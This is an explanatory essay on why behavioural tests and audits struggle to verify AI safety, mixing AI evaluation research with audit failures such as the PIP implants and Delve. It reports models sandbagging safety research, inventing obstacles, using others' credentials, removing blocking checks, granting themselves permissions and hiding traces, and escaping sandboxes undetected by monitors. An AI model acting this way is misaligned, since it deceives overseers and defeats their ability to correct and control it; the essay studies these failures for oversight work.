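Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and a model passes them by failing the tasks. It could therefore pass by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. At the end of 2025, this was mostly a worry about the future. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a UK AISI report, states that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously.

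In December 2025, UK AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Training a model further on the task brought out hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

OpenAI has since seen one of its models underperform without anyone asking it to. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers noticed that the model added unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

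OpenAI then gave the model matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work on capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. An OpenAI researcher says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation is that the model treated the safety tasks as suspect and did less of the work instead of refusing openly. The comparison could detect the underperformance without establishing the motive, because it needed only two versions of a task that should have been equally hard.

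A test could miss some misbehaviour even if the model never recognised that it was being tested. UK AISI tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage research and found no sabotage, but warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success. Such a model would pass any test in which sabotage seemed unlikely to succeed.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, turn these difficulties into an argument about law:

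1. AI laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping control, and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
2. Most of the available evidence comes from behavioural tests, which observe only a model's outputs.
3. A model that hides an aim during a test can produce the same outputs as a model that never had the aim.
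4. Behavioural tests therefore can't verify that a model has no hidden aims.

They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access to a model that a law's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent examiners have. To measure it, they sorted 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents by the access each seems to assume, from outputs alone to full access to the model's internals and beyond. They judge that no widely used tools could close the gap for California's SB-53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. They rate Singapore's AI Verify best because many of its claims concern things that tests can measure, such as bias.

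The claim about what laws require is the easiest to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text, and they acknowledge that a company may be able to comply by describing its own procedures. SB-53 replaced a vetoed bill and dropped its requirement for an outside judgment of safety. A law that accepts a company's own account doesn't require verification in any strict sense, though it may lead the public to believe someone has verified the model.

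The claim that different aims can produce the same outputs is much harder to dispute, and the Mythos 5 incident is an example. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in later tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Either would lead to the same good behaviour in the test, so we can't tell from the behaviour which is right.

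### What tests can still show

A clean record can't verify that a model has no hidden aim, because a model that hides its aim perfectly is just as likely to produce one as a model without a hidden aim. The record can still be useful evidence, because some models with hidden aims would fail to recognise the test or would hide the aim badly. In the earlier example, if only 10% of defective models escaped by recognising the test, effective recall would be 54%, and by the odds rule a pass would lower the chance of a defect from 20% to 10.8%.

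Nobody knows whether the right figure is 10% or 90%, and a clean record of outputs isn't enough to determine it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that aviation and medicine manage well with probabilities because engineers in those fields know fairly well how things fail, and because physics or chemistry limits what can happen. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough for a narrower property, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats two groups alike. They would change their minds if testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking at internals.

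More realistic tests might make that possible. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has new models continue them, while another AI model simulates the tools' responses. This removes many signs of a test, but an inconsistency in a simulated response can still reveal it. The company also gives auditing agents a lot of computing time to search for misbehaviour, and the agents change the task after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. Such failures are evidence of misbehaviour even if the model recognised the test. If the agents find nothing, the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

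Monitoring a system in use avoids the need to imitate reality. A model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is watching would also keep behaving well for as long as it believed it was being monitored. But the monitor must be able to see misbehaviour, and this is getting harder. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor and others argued that current oversight depends on features of AI systems that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text. They identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these features were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

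The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports some of the institute's results. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't see any of the thinking behind such an answer.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the cases that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring therefore still helps, but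 a developer would have to measure its recall again for each new model.

### Evidence from inside the model

Internal activity might distinguish two models when their outputs can't. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that inserted code to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the traces and described this as tidying up. This looked harmless from the outside, but researchers found that internal patterns linked to concealment and manipulation were active at the time. A tool that translates internal activity into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for this step.

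Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a probe detected hidden aims that well, a pass would lower the chance that a system has one from, say, 20% to about 1%. But researchers measured those rates on deception they had arranged. If the probe caught 30% of naturally occurring hidden aims, a pass would lower the chance only to 15%.

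Some evidence already suggests that recall varies. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes experiments with activation oracles, AI models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own. Developers often build such tools from the model they want to examine, so the tools may be least likely to find the faults they share with that model. In AuditBench, the auditing agent made fewer correct findings with honesty steering, which works on a model's internal activity, than with chat alone.

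Internal evidence can also give false reassurance. Konrad and colleagues cite a medical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well a model's internal activity registered a hazard and how well its answers reflected it. An auditor who saw that the model had registered a hazard might wrongly conclude that it would warn the patient.

Seth and Sankarapu know that internal evidence could mislead in this way. They propose a voluntary trial that combines three kinds of such evidence: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the network to see which ones matter, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside examiner would reproduce all three on secure hardware and publish the result either way. Agreement among the three would be stronger evidence than any one alone, although they could still share errors, as several AI reviewers do.

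The trial would leave much of the original problem unsolved. It would cover only claims that an examiner can test on prepared examples, such as "the model refuses detailed help with making biological weapons". "The model has no hidden aims" would not qualify until someone found a way to specify it. The secure hardware can also run the full set of experiments only on models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and the argument is mostly about larger ones.

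### Approving a use instead of a model

Konrad and colleagues think this search relies too heavily on internal evidence. They argue that institutions should approve particular uses of an AI system rather than the model in general, because ability varies so much between similar tasks. In one experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex management problem, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

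They compare approving an AI system to letting a surgeon operate. A hospital does this without a theory of how the surgeon's mind works, relying on evidence of competence in a defined role, records of results, liability for mistakes and the power to withdraw permission. They want each use of an AI system to meet six requirements, and strength in one can't make up for the absence of another: a defined scope, outputs that someone can check independently, monitoring, a responsible organisation, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing approval.

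This approach, called calibrated verification, is less vulnerable to evaluation awareness than a single test before release. Surgeons can also recognise an exam and take extra care, which is one reason to look at their results in the operating theatre as well. For a system that screens loan applications, where people can check, appeal and reverse decisions, it is hard to see what proof about hidden aims would add.

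The option to withdraw approval offers less protection when failures are hard to see or impossible to reverse. An agent with broad access to a company's computers might do nothing wrong for a year and then cause serious damage in an hour, and withdrawing its approval afterwards would not undo the damage. Seth and Sankarapu's argument is strongest for systems like this one.

Even where calibrated verification suits the use, it needs monitoring that often doesn't exist. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which only 9.0% of the documents included a study designed to follow the device after release. Their scoring system records whether each of the six arrangements is present and documented, so a hospital could satisfy all six with a monitoring plan that looked sound but missed most failures.

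## Procedural and substantive assurance

Procedural assurance is grounds for believing that people carried out prescribed steps. A record that a hospital has a monitoring plan and follows it gives this kind of assurance. Substantive assurance is grounds for believing that the system has the property under review, such as safety.

You can usually tell procedural from substantive assurance by asking whether the activity would have had a different result if the property were false. Suppose the property is "no outsider can read customer records", but an outsider can read them.

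| Activity | Would it have come out differently? |
|---|---|
| An engineer signs a checklist | Probably not, unless one of the items makes the engineer try to read the records as an outsider |
| An auditor certifies the company's security management system | Probably not, because a company can have good policies, follow them and still have a flaw in its code |
| Hired testers try to break in (a penetration test) | Yes, if they attack the right part of the system and are skilled enough to find the way in |
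| A team measures its code reviewer's recall on planted defects | No, because the recall would be the same whether or not the real code has this flaw |

Much depends on recall, but a measured recall is evidence about the reviewer. It becomes evidence about customer records only when someone combines it with the reviewer's verdict on the code that protects those records.

By the odds rule, a pass is evidence of soundness only if defective systems are less likely to pass than sound ones. Suppose engineers complete the checklist for 95% of sound releases but only 90% of defective ones, because careless teams also skip paperwork. A completed checklist then lowers the chance of a defect only from 20% to 19.1%.

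How much a passed review shows also depends on the property being reviewed. A security certificate is decent evidence that a company has a written policy on who may see customer records, since an auditor would probably notice if there were none. It is much weaker evidence about who can actually see them.

### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call an activity probatively blind if it provides "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They identify cases by three criteria: a specific activity took place, people intended or believed it to provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs did not change. These criteria exclude tests that nobody ran and warnings that managers believed but failed to act on.

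The third condition needs care, because a good test of a safe system also leaves beliefs unchanged. A test provides evidence of safety only if a bad result could have changed those beliefs. Rae and Alexander mostly avoid this difficulty by studying accidents, where the danger was certainly present.

One of their four cases is the Boeing 787, which had two battery failures in January 2013. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, had scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles and rejected less than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner's settings were too coarse to show either kind of defect. So even a physical inspection of every item can fail the test above.

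GS Yuasa had also driven a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit and concluded that the failure would not spread to other cells. The company properly documented only one such test, which used a development version of the battery and did not reach the maximum operating temperature. It had more than 14,000 similar cells in service without a case of runaway overheating. By the rule for clean records, this record shows only that fewer than about one in 4,700 would fail in similar use.

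Thales then used the conclusion in a risk assessment, Boeing reviewed that assessment, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's assessment. Each organisation had more reason to trust the conclusion than the one before, although none had added much evidence.

On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the test worked, but the crew explained the result away. They lowered the pressure in a pipe to see whether the cement in an oil well was holding. If the pressure then rose, fluid was leaking in, and it rose in three tests. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", ran a different version of the test on a smaller pipe, and accepted that result even though the pressure in the main pipe was still high. The well blew out and 11 people died. The question therefore has to cover the final verdict as well as the instrument reading.

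Before one space shuttle flight, a report gave a 99% probability that insulating foam would not break off one area of the fuel tank. The calculation left out several known losses and assumed that no foam had been lost on flights with no record of a loss. Investigators later estimated a 10% chance of losing the piece of foam in that area. On the next mission, in 2003, that piece broke off and hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return. During the flight, a computer model had predicted dangerous damage, but engineers discounted the result because they thought the model overestimated damage. They were unsure of their conclusion, but much of that uncertainty was left out of what the mission's managers were told.

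The fourth case is an Australian programme that subsidised home insulation in 2009, during which four people died. In its first months, auditors inspected less than 1% of installations. They were mainly looking for fraud, so they concentrated on paperwork. The audits were unsuited to finding dangerous work because they covered too few installations and did not focus on safety.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness:

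- People already believe that the system is safe.
- Their aim has moved from safety to compliance.
- A successful check is one that finds nothing.
- Managers want certainty.
- The team lacks the skill or the right technique.
- Safety staff work apart from the people who design or run the system.
- It would be hard to fix any problem they found.

They present these as cautious hypotheses, because they worked backwards from four disasters and did not compare them with projects that went well. They also think the conditions are common, so the list probably can't predict which project will fail. It is more useful for deciding which checks to doubt. For example, a developer that schedules its safety tests for the week before an announced launch meets the last condition.

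### Why audits drift towards paperwork

Safety work shifts toward compliance because it is much easier to show that a safety activity took place than to show that it made anything safer. Rae and Alexander note that the official report on one of the 787 fires contains the word "compliance" 58 times and "risk" 18 times, and that nearly all the mentions of compliance concern work that met the rules but proved inadequate.

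Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, built a broader argument on this problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other institutions. An auditor can't easily judge whether patients receive good care, but can check whether a hospital has a system for controlling quality and keeps records of it. Audits therefore often come to examine an organisation's controls instead of its work.

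The organisation then adapts. It may set up an office to produce the records while everyone else works as before, in which case the auditors learn little about the work. Or staff may change their work to suit the audit and neglect whatever the auditors don't look at. When an audited organisation fails, people often demand more audits without asking whether the earlier ones could have detected the problem.

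Power's argument explains why audits would drift in this direction, but it doesn't measure how far they have drifted. The incentive is clear in AI development. A company can show an auditor records of 40 safety evaluations in an afternoon. To show that any of the 40 would have caught a dangerous model, it would have to test them on known defects, and few companies publish such tests.

### The PIP breast implants

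The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with a cheap homemade gel instead of the required silicone. It sold nearly a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010, according to 20 Minutes' *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. They carried the CE mark, which allowed their sale across the European Union.

To use the mark, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier that a member state has accredited. It hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. A notice from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) describes the company's two tasks as assessing PIP's quality system for designing, making and inspecting implants, and examining the design file. Neither task required anyone to open an implant and test the gel. The certificate therefore meant that the design was acceptable on paper and that PIP had an acceptable system for following it.

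TÜV inspected the premises of the implant maker PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach. If PIP had used the wrong gel throughout and each visit had an independent 20% chance of revealing it, there would have been only about a 5% chance that all 13 would miss it. But PIP hid the gel during the annual audits, so each visit's chance of finding it was probably close to zero, and 13 visits gave little more assurance than one. In March 2010, after an unusual number of ruptures, French regulators inspected the company and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the file.

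PIP's purchase records could have exposed the fraud earlier. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the amount of approved gel PIP bought clearly didn't match the number of implants it sold. In a hypothetical case, a company that sold 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel each would need 30 tonnes, so if it bought only 10 tonnes of approved gel, at least two-thirds of the gel in its implants came from somewhere else. Comparing invoices with sales is paperwork, but it gives substantive assurance here because the figures would have matched if PIP had used the approved gel.

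TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the procedures of the manufacturer, PIP, not to test finished products, and that PIP deceived it with extensive false documentation. Criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded TÜV.

The civil courts took much longer to decide whether TÜV was also at fault. A French court found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) then held that under EU law a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It did have to take all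 necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply.

That rule leaves a gap, because an auditor who sees only what the manufacturer has prepared is unlikely to come across such evidence. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, partly closed this gap when it overturned the 2015 ruling. It held that the auditors should have investigated further because they had stated that they checked PIP's raw-material records.

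Appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found TÜV liable in 2021. According to a summary of the Aix ruling on the courts' website (cours-appel.justice.fr, 2021), unannounced checks would necessarily have exposed the hidden gel. The Paris court limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) confirmed that a notified body must check the devices or the purchase records, or visit unannounced, when there are warning signs. TÜV emphasises that the court's decisions that day quashed all or part of several appeal rulings and sent the case to another court, but Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that they definitively confirmed TÜV's responsibility. In January 2026, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each over defective breast implants, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés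 dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. The women's lawyer expects more such decisions over the next two years.

The main problem in the PIP case was that the audit examined something other than the property patients cared about. But the courts also found fault with the procedure itself, because the auditors had not properly done a check they said they had done. European rules have since moved towards substance. The Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive that applied to PIP, requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of what the factory makes.

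### The allegations against Delve

Nobody disputes that the inspections in the PIP affair took place, whereas Delve, an American startup, faces allegations that much of the auditing never happened. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security reports and certificates. The most common in the United States is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's security controls and gives an opinion on them. Business customers often ask for one before signing a contract.

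In March 2026, an anonymous, self-described customer of the company Delve accused it of faking compliance (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). DeepDelver alleges that Delve supplied records of board meetings and security tests that never took place, that it wrote the auditors' conclusions before the auditors had reviewed anything, and that the audit firms then signed. *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (Blasting News, 2026) reports the further claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were almost identical apart from the client's name, logo and signature.

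Some of the most telling allegations concern DeepDelver's own employer. The company's public security page was complete before any compliance work had begun, and it listed the same protections afterwards. The page listed a penetration test, but the company had only run an automated scan. Some laptops had no disk encryption, yet Delve still signed off on the company's compliance with the US health privacy law. If this is accurate, the company's security fell short in several ways without changing the outcome.

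DeepDelver also writes that Delve told customers none of its clients had ever failed an audit. If an honest auditor would fail just one client in 100, the chance of 494 audits without a failure would be about 0.7%. The clients may all have been sound, but a record this long is a good reason to test the auditors on a company known to have weak security.

Delve denies the allegations. It told reporters that independent accredited auditors, not Delve, issue the reports, and that customers choose their own auditor. In April, its founders described the posts as a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* quotes the chief executive, Karun Kaushik, as blaming a "malicious actor" who bought the service under false pretences and stole internal data. He also said that Delve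 had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard.

Delve argues, with some justification, that every compliance platform uses templates and that two companies with the same policies would naturally have similar reports. Identical wording is therefore weak evidence of fraud. Identical findings about companies with different security would be much stronger evidence, as would proof that someone wrote the conclusions before the audit.

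The argument that the auditors were responsible is less reassuring. In the Australian insulation programme, the outside consultants said they had only run the process by which the government department identified risks, while the department said it had hired them for their expertise. Similarly, when an auditor relies on a platform's evidence and the platform relies on the auditor's judgment, the company may go unexamined.

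By April, the startup investor Y Combinator had parted ways with Delve, and Delve had offered all its customers free re-audits and penetration tests from a new network of auditors. Those re-audits could provide the missing measurement if independent auditors checked how many of the controls described in the old reports were in place. Finding most of them would weaken the allegations, but the more that were missing, the less the original reports would have been worth. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones that face legal claims and regulators.

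### The case for procedure

For some properties, the record of a process is the best evidence available. A factory that fills vials with an injectable drug can't test them all for bacteria, because the test uses up the vial. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated and inspectors test 20, they find nothing 98% of the time. A record showing that the steriliser held the right temperature for long enough is much better evidence that the vials are sterile.

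But that record is good evidence only because people have tested the process on known defects. They put heat-resistant bacterial spores through the steriliser and check that none survive. Nobody has comparable evidence that any series of development steps removes hidden aims from an AI model. A record that a developer followed the steps is therefore weaker evidence, even though hidden aims are just the sort of property that is hard to measure directly.

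Another defence is that good process prevents defects, whether or not it reveals any. Rae and Alexander accept this, and think it makes sense to require practices known to improve safety. In the odds rule, such a practice changes the prior instead of the recall. If teams that follow it produce defective changes 10% of the time and other teams 20%, learning that a team follows it is stronger evidence than a pass from the reviewer with 33% recall, which lowered a 20% chance only to 15.7%.

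This argument requires evidence that the practice works, and that it still works once people have to follow it. Surgical checklists are a good test. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery in eight hospitals fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff began using a checklist. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pushed all hospitals to adopt one. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The Ontario hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and the earlier hospitals may have had more help in changing how their teams worked. Some staff may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt, which a completed form would not show.

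Records are worth keeping even when they prove nothing about safety today, because they help people investigate later. Investigators found both the PIP purchase records and the documents on the 787's nail test valuable. But this benefit often comes after the harm, and it depends on nobody having falsified the records. PIP's false documents helped the fraud continue, and made-up minutes of a board meeting would be worse than no minutes, because an investigator might believe them. Records that a machine makes automatically, or that a supplier or customer also holds, are harder to fake than a form that the audited company fills in.

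### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy and objectives, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certifier reviews documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation does these things. The standard follows the same general model as ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard that some of Delve's customers wanted to meet.

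Suppose a certified company sells a coding agent that is supposed never to delete files without permission. If the agent sometimes does, the certificate would probably look the same, since the certifier doesn't have to test the agent. But if the company doesn't investigate reports of deleted files, an auditor who asks to see the last ten reports could well find out. The certificate gives some substantive assurance about how the company is run and mostly procedural assurance about its products. For this reason, the rules for certifiers don't let a company use the certification mark in a way that suggests that a product conforms.

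The standard sets no minimum score for a model or a checker. A company might require itself to measure its code reviewer's recall every quarter. The auditor could correctly confirm that it did so four times last year, even if recall was 8% each time, unless the company's own criteria set a higher minimum. A customer who wants to know about the product should therefore ask for the measurements as well as the certificate, and should ask which parts of the business the certificate covers and which controls the company chose to leave out.

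PIP's certification went further than this in one respect. TÜV had to examine the design of the particular implant as well as the quality system, but it still did not detect the wrong gel.

### Human sign-off of AI decisions

Organisations often deal with doubts about an AI system by having a person approve its decisions, as Amazon did when it required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code. European data-protection law encourages this by restricting important decisions that a machine makes alone. Under regulators' guidance, the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and they must have the authority and competence to change the decision. These requirements are sensible, but a reviewer can meet them and still approve every decision.

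ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed off on refusing more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had selected the claims for refusal. Cigna disputed the report and described the software as a simple tool for routine, low-cost procedures. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if a refusal was wrong, the doctor would almost certainly have signed it anyway.

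More time doesn't help if the person sees only a reassuring summary. After the deaths in the Australian insulation programme, an inquiry questioned the responsible minister about not having found out how high the remaining risks were. The minister answered that the briefing went on to describe how officials proposed to manage them. The minister had the authority to stop the work but lacked the information that would have shown the need to stop it.

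An organisation can look at how often people overrule the AI, but a rate of zero is as hard to interpret as any other clean record. Someone who overrules 5% of decisions may also be overruling the wrong ones.

A better approach is to insert some recommendations known to be wrong and, if the reviewer approves any of them, cancel those before they take effect. The inserted errors should be rare, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as the radiologists did with rare cancers. If a reviewer stops 6 of 20 wrong recommendations, the estimated recall is 30%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 52%. The organisation could then try giving the reviewer more time, the original documents, or the case without the AI's recommendation, and see which raises recall.

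## What outside reviews of AI companies can establish

An AI company's customers and regulators have to judge an outside audit by its report, because they usually can't test the auditor by planting errors, as the company can with its own reviewers. Accountants help readers judge an audit report by offering two levels of assurance.

In an audit, accountants aim for reasonable assurance. They inspect records, ask banks to confirm balances and count some of the stock. They then give an opinion, for example that the accounts are fair in all material respects. An error is material if it is big enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. In a review, accountants aim only for limited assurance. They mostly question managers and look for figures that don't fit together, and they conclude that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material error. Even reasonable assurance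 is not absolute, and an audit can miss a well-hidden fraud.

A clean review means that no defect was found, so its value depends on its recall, the share of defects it would catch. Suppose 10% of companies have a material error in their accounts, and that a review would catch 40% of these errors and an audit 90%. If neither raises false alarms, the chance of an error is about 6% after a clean review and 1% after a clean audit.

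### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a similar scale for companies that build the most capable AI systems. It has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they assume | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them is true | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
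| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the system's internals, samples of training logs, detailed safety documents and staff | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | The auditors reproduced the company's tests of the model's abilities, and the company followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
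| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. When they wrote, auditors had carried out a few assessments at AAL-1, and AAL-4 was not yet feasible. People in some other industries would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit.

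What a review can establish depends as much on its assumptions as on the auditors' access. At AAL-2, for example, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests. Suppose the company ran 100 tests and misreported five. Auditors who choose ten at random have a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. If the company can influence which ten they choose, the chance may be zero.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at whole companies, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An audit of a well-protected public chatbot might not cover an internal version with wider permissions and fewer filters. It also might not cover the security of the model files, and a thief who stole them could run the model without any filters. Nor would it cover later changes, such as a filter the developer relaxes the day after the audit.

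None of the example conclusions is that a model is safe. The higher levels mainly make it harder for a company to deceive its auditors, and their example conclusions are about what the company did. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. An auditor could therefore know about every training run and still not notice that one produced a model with a hidden aim.

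Deeper access should help auditors find more problems, though some of the extra tools in AuditBench led them to find fewer. The AAL levels specify access, time and assumptions but set no minimum for the share of problems an audit must find, so two AAL-2 audits could differ greatly in that share.

### How a safety case joins evidence to a claim

An auditor with good access still has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. Engineers often do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965.

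A safety case starts with a top-level claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. For a coding agent, the top-level claim might be "The agent never deletes a user's file without permission." A simple argument could have three parts:

1. The file system blocks any deletion that has no matching entry in a permission log. The evidence is a proof about the file system.
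2. Only users can add entries to the log. The evidence is a set of attempts to add entries in other ways.
3. The agent has no way to delete a file except through the file system. The evidence is a review of its tools.

The case also needs an explanation of why these three claims are enough. If a team is 95% confident in each claim, and the doubts are unrelated, it should be only about 86% confident that all three are true.

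A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. A reviewer might notice that the agent can overwrite a file with blank text, which destroys the contents without deleting the file. Users could then lose their work even if all three claims were true. Another reviewer might find that the team tested the log before an update changed who could write to it. The team then has to fix the problem, find evidence against the objection, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

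Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes the search for defeaters central. It requires that no credible doubt that could change the conclusion remain at the end.

### The review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top-level claim was that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument had two steps:

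1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both steps are true, the conclusion follows, because a model that needs two abilities cannot succeed if it lacks either one. The argument also does not require showing what the model's aims are, which is much harder.

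*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case and listed their concerns separately, to avoid influencing one another. Later they mapped out ways the model could cause harm, searched the argument for defeaters and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing against important parts of it.

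The property under review was unclear. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android.

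They also found evidence against the first step, DeepMind's argument that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. In two cases, people caused great damage without needing any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent millions of orders into the market in 45 minutes.

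The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. The CrowdStrike incident is a good example. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could exclude them by narrowing its claim to deliberate harm. But controls that let through an accidental error might also let through deliberate harm that looked the same.

For the second step, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them, which is the same comparison as in the odds rule. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in real use. The tests of situational awareness were narrow, and the safety case did not rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose.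 The reviewers expressed these judgments in words because they thought probabilities would be too subjective.

They also objected that the case had no clear expiry. The argument relies on the models lacking certain abilities, but DeepMind is likely to build those abilities, because developers find models more useful when they better understand their circumstances. The case should therefore state which test results would make it invalid.

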